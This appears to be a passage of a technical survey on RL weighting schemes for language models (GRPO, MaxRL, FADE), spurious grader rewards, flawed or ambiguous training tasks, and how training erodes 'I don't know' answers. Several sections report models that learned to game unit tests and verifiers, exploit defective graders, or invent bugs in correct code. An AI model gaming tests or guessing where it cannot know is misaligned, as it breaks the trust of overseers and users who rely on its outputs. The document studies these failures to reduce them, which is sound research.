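Suppose that, under Saparina and Lapata's reward for ambiguous questions, one of 16 responses covers both valid answers and earns 1, while the other 15 cover one answer and earn 0.5. All 16 share the credit for thresholds below 0.5, so each gets 0.03. The complete response alone gets the credit for the higher thresholds, which adds 0.5. Subtracting the average credit leaves the complete response with an advantage of +0.47 and each of the others with −0.03.

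If eight of the 16 responses had covered both answers, their advantages would have added up to 0.25. The single complete response therefore gets nearly twice the combined advantage of eight. Under ordinary reward training it would get about a quarter of their combined advantage, and under GRPO about half. If a model seldom lists both readings, tail-likelihood training should teach it to do so faster.

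Ramasubramanian and colleagues also tested a maze task that gave partial credit for getting closer to the goal. Their starting models found a shortest path in 0.01% to 1% of attempts. Tail-likelihood training learned reliably from the weakest of these models, but GRPO and RLOO did not. The methods performed similarly when the starting model succeeded more often. On a task of clicking the right part of a screen, tail-likelihood training and RLOO had similar single-attempt accuracy, but the tail-likelihood models needed only 4 to 8 attempts to match RLOO's pass@1024.

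Their last experiment shows a drawback of tail-likelihood training that matters for cautious behaviour. They asked Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite slow programs to run faster. An incorrect program earned a reward of 0, and a correct one earned a reward equal to its speedup, so copying the input earned 1. Before training, 74.4% of attempts were incorrect and only 2.1% were both correct and faster. Under GRPO and RLOO, the model soon learned to copy the input, so over 98% of its programs were correct but no faster. Tail-likelihood training raised the mean reward to 2.92 but produced more incorrect programs.

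Copying is a safe fallback in that task, much as abstention can be when a question is doubtful. Suppose that abstaining earns 0.5, a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, and that an attempt succeeds 2% of the time. Expected reward favours always abstaining. Under the exact tail-likelihood objective, if the model attempts an answer with probability q, training maximises

½ log(1 − 0.98q) + ½ log(0.02q),

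which is highest at q = 0.51. The model would attempt an answer about half the time, even though 98% of its attempts fail. The logarithm makes it very costly to give up all chance of a full reward.

Small groups prevent this outcome. With 16 rollouts per prompt, the limit on the weights is low enough that always abstaining remains optimal. Attempting the task becomes better than abstaining only with at least 51 rollouts. The extra computation for more rollouts is meant to improve the method by bringing it closer to its ideal objective, but in this example it would also make the model more likely to risk an attempt instead of abstaining.

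### Where the extra weight helps

Heckel and colleagues compared four weightings with GRPO and RLOO on TinyZero, a set of arithmetic puzzles like the one about 952. The untrained Qwen2.5-3B model solved about 2.5% of the test puzzles. The table gives each method's effective weight at three pass rates and the model's final accuracy.

| Method | Effective weight | 1 of 16 correct | 8 of 16 correct | 15 of 16 correct | Final accuracy |
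|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-R | 1−p | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.06 | about 0.80 |
| Sqrt-R | √(1−p) | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.25 | about 0.80 |
| Plateau-R | ½ below p = ½, then √(p(1−p)) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | about 0.80 |
| Uniform-R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | about 0.74 |
| GRPO | √(p(1−p)) | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.24 | about 0.74 |
| RLOO | p(1−p) | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.06 | about 0.74 |

All the methods reached about 0.74 after 150 to 200 steps. The first three then kept improving, which Heckel and colleagues attribute to the many puzzles that still had low pass rates. Three runs of Linear-R gave similar results, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

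Uniform-R and Plateau-R both give a puzzle with one success the same weight as a puzzle with eight, but Uniform-R did no better than GRPO. Unlike Plateau-R, Uniform-R also gives full weight to puzzles that the model nearly always solves. Plateau-R's gain may therefore depend on giving easy prompts less influence as well as giving hard prompts more.

The advantage disappeared for models that already reasoned fairly well. Heckel and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the weightings when they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the MATH problems or a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on DAPO's problems. On MATH, few problems had a pass rate just above zero after 90 steps, so the extra weight could have little effect.

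In their theory, which follows a single prompt and assumes a perfect grader, the best weighting also depends on the conditions. If each method has the same total objective weight to distribute between the starting and target values of p, GRPO reaches the target in the fewest updates. If the comparison also counts the rollouts needed to find a success, whose number grows as 1/p, Sqrt-R is best. So extra weight on hard prompts makes most sense when successes are rare and rollouts take up most of the compute.

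A simpler way to favour hard prompts is to draw them more often. Kimi k1.5, a model from 2025, was trained on problems sampled in proportion to 1 minus their pass rate. Combined with GRPO, this gives an effective weight of √p × (1−p)^1.5, which peaks at p = 0.25 instead of 0.5. A prompt with p = 0.01 then has 39% of the weight of one with p = 0.5, compared with 20% under plain GRPO. Heckel and colleagues tested a weighting based on this rule on TinyZero, and it did worse than their own asymmetric methods.

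#### Groups in which every rollout fails

MaxRL and Linear-R compute the same advantages whenever at least one rollout succeeds. When none does, MaxRL skips the group, while Linear-R gives every rollout an advantage of −1. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that skipping works better. Heckel and colleagues found the reverse on TinyZero, where Plateau-R was less stable and less accurate when it skipped these groups, though still better than GRPO. But when they trained a Llama model that solved only 1.3% of GSM8K problems, the failed groups dominated the updates, so they had to skip those groups for the first 50 to 100 steps.

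Penalising these groups has little effect on average. Since p × g₊ + (1−p) × g₋ = 0, pushing away from the average failure gradient g₋ is the same as moving along the average success gradient g₊, scaled by p/(1−p). At p = 0.01, that factor is only about 1%. If p is zero, the penalties cancel on average and add only noise, so on a prompt with no acceptable answer they don't consistently push the model toward abstaining.

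The penalties may still encourage exploration. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) shows that with the Adam optimizer, an update that penalises more than it rewards raises the probability of words the model has not sampled. That makes the model's output more varied, which could have helped on TinyZero.

Weighting can't help with a prompt the model never solves, because there is no success to reinforce. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems that it almost never solved, even with many attempts. Ordinary training made about 6% of them solvable. Training on pass@k did no better, and larger values of k did worse. MaxRL may have the same problem, since its gradient is a sum of pass@k gradients. Showing the model the first part of a human-written solution during training did help, and the model could then solve 10% more of the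 hard problems on its own.

The same experiments also give a reason to limit the influence of easy prompts. When Qu, Setlur and colleagues mixed easy problems with hard ones, the model soon improved on the easy ones and then stalled on the hard ones. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) offers a possible explanation. Under ordinary training without a baseline, a prompt's share of the update grows with its success probability, so progress on an easy prompt increases its influence on the next step. Osband's remedy amplifies successful responses that the model considered unlikely and shrinks the penalty on unlikely failures. On handwritten digit recognition, it closed about half the gap between reinforcement learning and training on the correct labels.

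### The argument for a moving target

Decugis and colleagues accept that ordinary training neglects hard prompts but object to favouring those prompts throughout training. A hard prompt produces very few successful samples, so its training signal is noisy. As the model improves, fewer groups contain both successes and failures, and the problems left unsolved are "often noisy or out of reach". A method that keeps concentrating on these problems bases a growing share of each update on noise.

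The alternative starts from the effective weight p(1−p)^α, which peaks at p = 1/(1+α). Setting α = 1 gives ordinary reward training, and α = 2 moves the peak to p = 1/3. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, weights that peaked between p = 0.25 and p = 0.4 gave the best pass@100.

The FADE method adjusts α during training:

1. It keeps running averages of the success rate over all prompts and of the entropy, which measures how varied the model's word choices are.
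2. It sets α so that the weight peaks at the average success rate.
3. If the entropy falls below a target, it strengthens the penalty on failed rollouts, by a factor of up to 3.3.

Early on, when the average success rate is perhaps 20%, α is 4 and a prompt with p = 0.01 has 31% of the weight of one with p = 0.5. This share falls to 4% once the average reaches 50%, the same as under ordinary reward training, and to 2.4% at an average of 80%. FADE therefore gives moderately hard prompts more weight at first and gradually reduces the weight of those that remain unsolved. If a model learns to ask clarifying questions only late in training, the prompts from which it could learn when to ask may have lost most of their influence by then.

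Decugis and colleagues trained two models on programming problems and compared FADE with Dr. GRPO and a fixed α of 2:

| LiveCodeBench, version 6 | 7B model, pass@1 | 7B model, pass@100 | 32B model, pass@1 | 32B model, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 37.4% | 62.5% | 62.0% | 83.7% |
| Fixed α = 2 | 40.3% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 82.9% |
| FADE | 40.7% | 68.2% | 63.1% | 85.3% |

FADE's lead over the fixed weight is less clear elsewhere. On version 5 of the benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model performed about equally well with the two methods, scoring 56.1% and 56.3% on a single attempt. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, FADE with the same settings raised the model's single-attempt accuracy from 21.3% to 28.6%, but its pass@100 fell slightly, from 70.8% before reinforcement learning to 68.3%.

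These comparisons don't include MaxRL, but a separate one on software engineering tasks does. On those tasks, the chance that all k attempts fail falls roughly as k^(−b), so a larger b means that additional attempts help more. The starting model had b = 0.39. Dr. GRPO lowered it to 0.34 and MaxRL lowered it to 0.37, while a fixed α of 2 left it at 0.39. A moderate preference for hard prompts was enough to preserve the benefit of repeated attempts.

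Dr. GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy on these tasks from 44% to 77% for those outside the training set and from 44% to 74% for those in it. Most of the improvement on each task therefore came from updates on other tasks. This weakens the case for carefully tuning each prompt's weight, at least when the prompts call for similar skills. Training on many prompts that call for a direct answer may not help in the same way with requests that call for a clarifying question.

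The results support FADE's schedule more than its explanation. A model could benefit from moving on to easier prompts whether the unsolved ones are faulty, impossible or just hard. Chakma and colleagues' retest of discarded prompts suggests that many are just hard.

### How false rewards add up

Suppose that a grader accepts every correct response and wrongly accepts 2% of the others. If the model truly succeeds with probability t, the measured success probability is

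p = t + 0.02 × (1−t),

and the share of rewarded responses that are spurious is 0.02 × (1−t) / p.

| True success probability | Measured success probability | Spurious share of rewarded responses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 2% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 15% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 66% |
| 0, because no right answer exists | 2% | 100% |

A grader that looks 98% reliable can therefore be wrong about most of the responses it marks as successes on a hard prompt. The prompt's weight determines how much these mistakes affect training.

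Suppose the model truly solves each of 90% of the training prompts half the time, and the other 10% have no right answer. The next table shows the share of the total push toward rewarded responses that would go to spurious ones, assuming the difference between the average success and the average failure is the same size for every prompt.

| Training objective | Exact objective | With 16 rollouts |
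|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| GRPO | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Log-success (MaxRL with 16 rollouts) | 20% | 7.3% |

A filter that keeps only prompts with pass rates from 20% to 80% would remove nearly all the impossible prompts and bring the figure down to about 2%. At small group sizes, MaxRL's weights are limited, which keeps it from fully correcting the neglect of hard prompts but also keeps its figure below the exact objective's 20%. The figure rises toward 20% as the number of rollouts grows.

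The effect of these rewards on the model depends on whether the grader's errors follow a pattern. If the grader accepts 2% of wrong responses at random, no change in behaviour can raise p on an impossible prompt, so the average gradient is zero. The updates are then only noise, which a larger weight amplifies. If the grader accepts a particular kind of wrong response, such as a confident guess of a common number, training will make that kind of response more common. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding that systematic false acceptances can make training collapse in ways that the overall error rate does not predict.

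Ordinary training has some protection against rare mistakes. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove, for a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients, that wrong rewards have a negligible effect over a limited training time if they fall only on responses the model is very unlikely to give. This is because each response's influence on the update shrinks with its probability. Dividing by p can undo this protection if the only accepted responses are rare mistakes, because p is then small and the weight 1/p scales their influence back up.

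Random false acceptances by the grader also reduce the extra weight on hard but valid prompts, where it would be useful. If such a prompt has a true success probability of 1%, its log-success weight should be 100. False acceptances raise the measured probability to about 3%, which lowers the weight to 34.

Some task formats have much higher error rates than 2%. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) calls a reward spurious when flawed reasoning leads to the right option. If a model reasons correctly 10% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options, it picks the right one on 32.5% of attempts, and 69% of those successes are guesses. With ten options, guesses still make up 47% of successes. Such a question has a moderate pass rate, so a filter would keep it.

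Badly posed prompts can have high error rates too. The problem about erased integers lost the words "starting with 1", and the grader accepts every response that silently assumes the missing condition. If few rollouts make that assumption at first, MaxRL strongly reinforces it as a rare success.

### Training on impossible and faulty tasks

Experiments show that models learn from rewards of this kind. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) trained models with GRPO in a sound environment and again with a defect in the data or the grader. It continued the defective runs until their reward exceeded that of the sound runs. The models from the defective runs exploited the defect and lost much of their ability to reason about the task.

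*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied tasks in which a model should work out a general rule. Models trained with verifiable rewards sometimes exploited weaknesses in the grader instead, and did so more often on complex tasks. The study also showed that the training signal can directly cause these shortcuts.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses impossible tasks for testing, not training. It trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on programming tasks with exploitable tests, then tested it on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description and a model can pass only by gaming them. Earlier training meant to give the model good character did not prevent it from gaming the tests.

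The closest case to a badly posed request is a debugging task with no bug. *Honesty Is a Race* cites work by Zhan and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning with unit tests as the only reward taught models to report bugs in code that was already correct. A user who asks "where is the bug?" about a correct program has made a false assumption, and the trained model reports a bug anyway.

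These experiments show that faulty rewards can teach models to guess and to game tests, but none isolates the effect of prompt weighting. The main tests of MaxRL and Linear-R used mazes, arithmetic and mathematics, where graders accept relatively few wrong answers, so they measured the benefits under favourable conditions. A direct test would add impossible prompts to one of those training sets, keep the same imperfect grader, and compare how often models guess after training with GRPO or with MaxRL.

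## Whether a pass rate can identify a badly posed prompt

Some filters drop prompts that the model rarely solves, while some objectives give those prompts more weight. Both use the pass rate regardless of why it is low. With few rollouts, the pass rate may be far from the true success probability p, and sampling more would correct this. But even knowing p exactly might not be enough to tell whether the prompt is difficult, ambiguous or faulty.

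### How reproducible a "hard" label is

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, describe prompts that a model sometimes solves during training but fails to learn. They call a prompt unlearnable if its pass rate over 32 rollouts is still below 0.1 when training ends, and they exclude prompts that never earned a reward. In September 2026, Chakma and colleagues re-examined this finding by training their small Qwen model five times with different random seeds, using 8 rollouts per prompt and the same 0.1 threshold.

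The average reward on the "unlearnable" prompts did rise, but only by 0.042 per 100 steps, compared with 0.112 for the hard prompts that Chen and colleagues had classed as learnable. It is much less certain which prompts should get the label. With 8 to 16 rollouts per prompt, Chakma and colleagues put the overlap between repeated measurements at a Jaccard index of only 0.63 to 0.73. If two measurements each label 100 prompts as hard and share 80 of them, the index is 80/120, or 0.67. Reaching 0.80 takes about 40 rollouts per prompt, and reaching 0.90 is projected to take 242.

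These figures come from a statistical model of how p varies across the prompts, which they fitted to 128 rollouts per prompt. Its predictions have been fairly accurate. It predicted 0.81 for 40 rollouts and 0.84 for 64, and they later measured 0.85 and 0.87. The figure of 242 lies beyond the range of the data, and they advise measuring directly before acting on it.

Most of the instability comes from prompts near the threshold. With 16 rollouts, a prompt counts as hard if at most one succeeds. The binomial distribution gives the probability of this, q, and a prompt is labeled hard in both of two independent measurements with probability q².

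| True p | Labelled hard in one measurement | Hard in both | Hard in only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 81% | 66% | 31% |
| 0.10 | 51% | 26% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 28% | 8% | 41% |
| 0.30 | 3% | 0.1% | 5% |

The predicted index is the average of q² over all prompts divided by the average of 2q − q², the chance of being in at least one set. More rollouts narrow the range of p where the label is uncertain. With 128 rollouts, a prompt with p = 0.05 gets the label about 99% of the time, but one at exactly 0.1 still gets it about half the time. The number of rollouts needed therefore depends on how many prompts lie near the threshold, so 242 is not a general recommendation.

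With 32 rollouts, the agreement index was 0.80 between two measurements of the same model and 0.75 between models from different training runs. Resampling alone therefore reproduces about four fifths of the disagreement between runs, so training differences add relatively little.

Combining labels from several runs can give worse results. Chakma and colleagues started with 292 prompts that had low pass rates over 128 rollouts. Dropping every prompt that earned no reward in at least one of the five runs left 74, while dropping only those that earned no reward in any of the five left 228. Pooling rollouts before applying the threshold works better. A single estimate from 128 rollouts had an index of 0.88, compared with 0.79 when the rollouts were split into four blocks of 32 and the label was required in every block.

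The stricter rule had removed the 218 prompts mentioned earlier, of which the model later solved 116. A solvable prompt can easily go a whole run without a success. Each prompt came up about 6.7 times per run, for a total of about 54 rollouts. If its success probability p stayed at 0.01, a prompt would have a 58% chance of no successes in one run and a 99% chance of no successes in at least one of five. Even the 102 prompts without a success in 128 rollouts may be solvable, since a prompt with p = 0.02 has about an 8% chance of failing all 128.

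Unstable labels do not necessarily reduce average accuracy much. Chakma and colleagues trained some models without the prompts that all five runs had labelled hard, and others without the prompts that at least one run had labelled hard. The second rule removed more than five times as much usable training signal, yet accuracy on 500 held-out problems differed by 0.25 points. The experiment could not reliably detect differences below about 0.9 points, and it used only problems with definite answers.

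### Pass rates from the groups that remain

A pipeline can also distort pass rates by recording them only for the groups that it trains on. For a hard prompt, nearly all the uniform groups that GRPO ignores or dynamic sampling discards are failures, so the remaining ones make the prompt look easier. In January 2026, *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* worked out the size of this effect. With G rollouts, the average pass rate in the remaining groups is

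(p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1−p)^G).

With p = 0.1 and G = 8, the average pass rate in the remaining groups is 0.176. Before any division by the standard deviation, a correct rollout should have an advantage of 1 − p = 0.90, but it gets 0.79 on average because its own success raises the group average that GRPO subtracts. The other seven rollouts contribute 0.7 successes on average, so the group's average pass rate is 1.7/8, or about 0.21. A failed rollout in one of the remaining groups gets −0.17 on average instead of −0.10.

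The effect on training may be smaller than it appears from these numbers. At p = 0.5, a correct rollout gets 0.44 instead of 0.50, which is nearly the same proportional shortfall, so a higher learning rate would largely make up for both shortfalls. The paper also notes that the group's pass rate is an unbiased estimate of p when averaged over all groups, including those that give no update.

Discarding groups distorts difficulty labels more. For a prompt with p = 0.01, the average pass rate in the remaining groups is 0.129, which is only about a quarter lower than for a prompt with p = 0.1, even though the model solves that prompt ten times as often. Developers can avoid this distortion by logging every group before they discard any, as Chakma and colleagues did.

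### Two prompts with the same success probability

Now suppose that p is known exactly. One prompt is a clear but difficult problem that the model solves 30% of the time. Another is ambiguous, and the model answers either reading correctly but adopts the intended one in only 30% of rollouts. Both have p = 0.3. For both, the chance of k successes in N rollouts is

C(N, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(N−k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k rollouts out of N. Since the two explanations predict every possible pass rate equally well, no number of rollouts favours either. After 1,000 rollouts, one would know p to within about 0.03 and still know nothing more about the cause. Statisticians call this a problem of identification, as opposed to noise.

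A pass rate can still be evidence about whether a prompt is badly posed if such prompts are more common at some pass rates than at others. In the invented training set from the discussion of filters, 20% of all prompts are ambiguous, but the share is 47% among prompts with p = 0.05 and 9% among those with p = 0.5. Finding these shares in a real training set requires examining the prompts by some means other than their pass rates.

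### Flawed tasks among those a model never solves

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, did this for SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks taken from GitHub. In each task, the model sees a description of a problem in a code repository and writes a fix, and hidden tests decide the reward. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each test requirement without seeing any pass rates and flagged those that might reject a correct fix. A flag counted only if one of the two wrote a reasonable alternative fix that the tests rejected.

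Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had such a flaw. About half of these involved behaviour not requested in the description. Others depended on an exact message, an unnamed interface or an arbitrary design choice. These tasks are badly posed because their descriptions omit information needed to pass the grader.

In a sample of 512 tasks, a pass rate of zero was evidence of a flaw. A 9-billion-parameter model failed all eight attempts at 77 of the tasks, and 57 of those (74%) were flawed, compared with 20% of the tasks it solved in some attempts but not all. Human labels from a separate project showed a similar gap, 61% against 21%.

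It is still a poor way to find flawed tasks. The model had solved the sample's other 85 flawed tasks at least once. A rule that labels only the tasks the model never solved as flawed would be right for 407 of the 512 tasks (79%), compared with 72% for labeling every task sound. The rule would catch a larger share of the flaws in the pool the sample came from, since the model never solved 54% of the tasks there, and Zhang and colleagues had limited such tasks to 15% of the sample.

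The flawed tasks that this rule misses also influence training more. They supplied 19.5% of the groups with mixed rewards, compared with 0.9% for the flawed tasks that the model had never solved. One task is to add a warning about an outdated feature. The description doesn't give the warning's wording, but the hidden test accepts only the original developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, every fix added a warning. The two that passed reproduced the sentence, and four others failed only because of the wording.

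Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two held-out benchmarks than models trained on the original sample. Replacing the never-solved tasks with sometimes-solved ones did not improve scores on average. The share of flawed tasks probably differs in mathematics, where a correct number can fail a check in fewer ways than a correct program can.

Pass rates are also a weak guide to which hard problems will improve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined 18 trained versions of two 1.5-billion-parameter models on competition problems that the original models solved at most about 10% of the time. The correlation between a problem's starting pass rate and its later gain was 0.19 for one model and 0.29 for the other. Results were consistent enough across training runs that a perfect predictor could have exceeded 0.9. A larger model's pass rate had higher correlations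 with the gains, at 0.52 and 0.45, perhaps partly because a stronger model's success shows that the problem can be solved as written.

### Clusters of answers

The pass rate doesn't record which answers the failed rollouts gave. In the example with p = 0.3, the ambiguous prompt produces the same alternative answer in the other 70% of rollouts, whereas wrong answers to a difficult problem may vary. Two stable clusters of answers would therefore suggest that the prompt has two readings.

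Disagreement among sampled answers has been a weak sign of ambiguity in tests. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, sampled answers to questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of factual questions, many of which have several readings. They grouped the answers by meaning and checked whether ambiguous questions produced more groups. With Llama-3.1-8B, this method ranked a random ambiguous question above a random clear one with probability 0.54, where guessing gives 0.50. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.71 to 0.73, though they had the advantage of labelled examples. On two other datasets, these classifiers scored no higher than 0.60.

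*Why Don't You Know?* found that models often settle on one reading and repeat it, which hides the ambiguity. This lowered the uncertainty estimates from every family of methods the study compared, not only those based on agreement between answers.

Asking a model to list the plausible answers can bring out readings that it wouldn't choose by itself. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) tried this in *What Is a Clarification?* on 100 carefully checked ambiguous questions. They scored how well each method recovered the valid answers that the model knew, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and spurious answers. GPT-5.5 scored 68 with a single list and 62 with 50 separate samples. Listing did worse than sampling for the much smaller Qwen3-4B, which scored 23 with a list and 33 with samples.

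Their own method, CircleClar, checks each listed answer:

1. Ask the model several times for all plausible answers to the question.
2. For each answer, have the model rewrite the question so that only this answer fits.
3. Have the model answer the rewritten question repeatedly, and keep the original answer if it reliably comes back.

For "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", the rewritten questions would specify either the 1967 film, where the answer is Sterling Holloway, or the 2016 film, where it is Scarlett Johansson. The number of remaining answers was the best overall signal of ambiguity in the comparison, and most of the other methods performed close to chance.

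Tang and colleagues count a question as ambiguous only if the model can answer at least two of its readings. If the model can answer for only one of the films, the question counts as clear for that model, even though a grader might want the other answer. A false answer that the model gives consistently also passes the check. If used to choose training prompts, the method would therefore miss some ambiguous requests and wrongly flag some clear ones.

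Researchers have also looked for signals in the question's wording and in failed rollouts. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) traces uncertainty to parts of the question, and its scores tend to be higher for ambiguous questions than for clear ones. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) found that failed rollouts show more uncertainty near the beginning on prompts the model later solves. That may help developers decide which unsolved prompts to keep, but it doesn't explain why the others remain unsolved.

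### Disagreement among annotators

If several people understand a request differently, that is more direct evidence of ambiguity than a model's answers. But reviewers can agree that a task is sound and still miss what it leaves out. Three experts independently reviewed each of the 1,699 candidates for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a later audit of 138 of the 500 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve. The audit still found flaws, and Zhang and colleagues write that most of the frequently failed tasks had tests that reject valid solutions.

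According to Zhang and colleagues, an OpenAI audit judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark, to be broken, even though people had written explicit requirements for them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the audit flagged likely flaws by examining models' attempts and the records of their failures. Low pass rates and failed attempts can therefore help reviewers decide which tasks to check, even if they cannot establish what is wrong.

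In SWE-Gym, tasks that raters disagreed on were difficult to judge, but they were about as likely to be flawed as other tasks. The two AI models mostly flagged the same tasks, with an agreement score of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second review was needed for 374 tasks, mostly because their ratings conflicted or were uncertain. It cleared 171 of them and left 203, or 54%, rated as flawed, almost the same share as among all the tasks.

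These raters judged whether a test was fair. A more direct check for ambiguity would be to ask several people to write down what they think a prompt means. Differences between their answers would show which readings the prompt allows.

### Supplying the missing information

A more direct check is to find what a prompt leaves out, add it and measure the pass rate again. In the example with p = 0.3, stating the intended reading would raise the ambiguous prompt's success probability to nearly 1 and leave the difficult prompt's at 0.3. Four rollouts on each reworded prompt can then distinguish the two cases, which no number of rollouts on the original prompts could do, because the difficult prompt would succeed all four times less than 1% of the time.

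When Zhang and colleagues added missing requirements to flawed tasks, the model's successes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight, while remeasuring unchanged tasks gave a change of 0.0. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven. However, good repairs were hard to write, and only 184 of 588 attempts passed the team's checks.

A higher pass rate after adding text doesn't prove that the prompt was missing information, because hints also help with difficult problems. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) describes 98 valid mathematics problems that a model had never solved. After seeing a simpler subproblem that used a skill needed for the original, the model solved 78 of them at least once, with an average accuracy of 47%. The added text must therefore explain what the prompt asks for without revealing how to do it. Zhang and colleagues had two models check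 whether each added requirement gave away the solution.

A model can also read the task and look for missing information, which takes less compute because nothing has to be run. In the SWE-Gym audit, Claude's ratings alone matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks and GPT's on 95%, compared with 79% for the rule based on never-solved tasks. This comparison is somewhat biased toward the ratings, because they helped determine the verdicts and covered a different mix of tasks. Two of the researchers, who didn't know the verdicts, partly confirmed them. Of 45 flagged requirements, both judged 33 to depend on information the model could not have had. Among 30 unflagged requirements, one found three such cases and the other found one.

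For the request about horror films and thrillers, a developer could write one version for each reading of the budget and sample a few rollouts on each. If rollouts on one version nearly always match the stored query while those on the original request rarely do, the low pass rate comes from the ambiguity. If neither version succeeds, the stored query may be wrong, or the model may not be able to write the query yet, and somebody would have to read the stored query to find out which.

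## Unanswerable questions and the loss of "I don't know"

A developer who finds training prompts with missing information can delete them, or keep them and reward the model for noticing the gap. Shi and colleagues tested both policies. They trained models on mathematics problems that all had answers, then repeated the training after making some of the problems unanswerable, and rewarded the models for saying "I don't know" to those.

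### How the experiment worked

The problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition questions. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote some of them so that nobody could answer them. It could choose among five kinds of change, or leave a problem alone if no change looked natural:

| Change | Example from the instructions to o3-mini |
|---|---|
| Delete a key fact | A sponsored 5-kilometre race becomes a race of unstated length |
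| Make a key fact vague | 20 white pebbles become "more than 20" |
| Add an impossible condition | A machine produces 30 cans every 0 minutes |
| Ask about something absent | Three people share marbles, and the question is about a fourth |
| Delete the question | A problem about two sisters' ages ends in "How?" |

Two of the researchers checked 300 random samples and judged about 87% of o3-mini's changes correct, compared with 67% for GPT-4o. The judgments were difficult even for them, and their agreement score was only 0.52. Some of the questions in the other 13% were probably still solvable, and on those the grader rewarded only "I don't know".

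Every prompt, altered or not, included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Only the correct answer earned a reward of 1 on unaltered problems, and only "I don't know" did on altered ones.

Shi and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used PPO for 200 steps of 1,024 responses, with one rollout per prompt, so each model attempted each problem about five times. The KL penalty coefficient was only 0.001, which did little to keep the models close to their original behavior. Altered problems made up 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training set.

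### Refusals before and after training

Three test sets contained only unanswerable questions: 600 math word problems from UMWP, 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware (such as where all aliens live), and 246 altered competition problems that people had verified.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% after ordinary training, which used no altered problems. Refusals fell for all four models on all three test sets, in some cases by more than 80%. The table compares models after ordinary training with models trained on a set in which 10% of the problems were altered.

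| Refusal rate without / with 10% altered problems | UMWP | SelfAware | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 / 0.85 | 0.09 / 0.99 | 0.02 / 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 / 0.81 | 0.01 / 0.94 | 0.01 / 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.01 / 0.70 | 0.00 / 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.16 / 0.35 | 0.00 / 0.01 |

The SelfAware column is striking because the altered training problems were all mathematical. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. They may be right, but the test can't establish this, because a model that said "I don't know" to everything except mathematics problems would also score close to 1 on SelfAware. They didn't test answerable factual questions.

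The altered problems also lowered accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on GSM8K, from 0.23 to 0.19 on the undergraduate problems in Minerva, and from 0.57 to 0.50 on a set of 40 competition questions, while its score on MATH-500 stayed at 0.72. Its average over five benchmarks fell by 3.6 points, and the other models lost 2.0 to 2.8 points. Shi and colleagues call the loss minimal, but 3.6 points is about as much as Bae and colleagues gained from their best filter. With 50% altered problems, accuracy fell much further, from about 0.55 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 for the Llama model.

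### Why "I don't know" disappears

Suppose a model outputs "I don't know" on an answerable problem with probability r, and otherwise gives an answer that is right with probability t. Its success probability is p = (1−r)t. "I don't know" always earns 0, which is below the average reward whenever p is above zero, so that response's advantage is negative on average.

To see how strongly training discourages the phrase, let a single number θ control it, with r = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). An objective with weight w(p) then changes θ in proportion to

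−w(p) × t × r(1−r).

When r is small, this is roughly −r times the figure in the table.

| Training objective | t = 0.01 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| GRPO, idealised | 0.10 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Log-success | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

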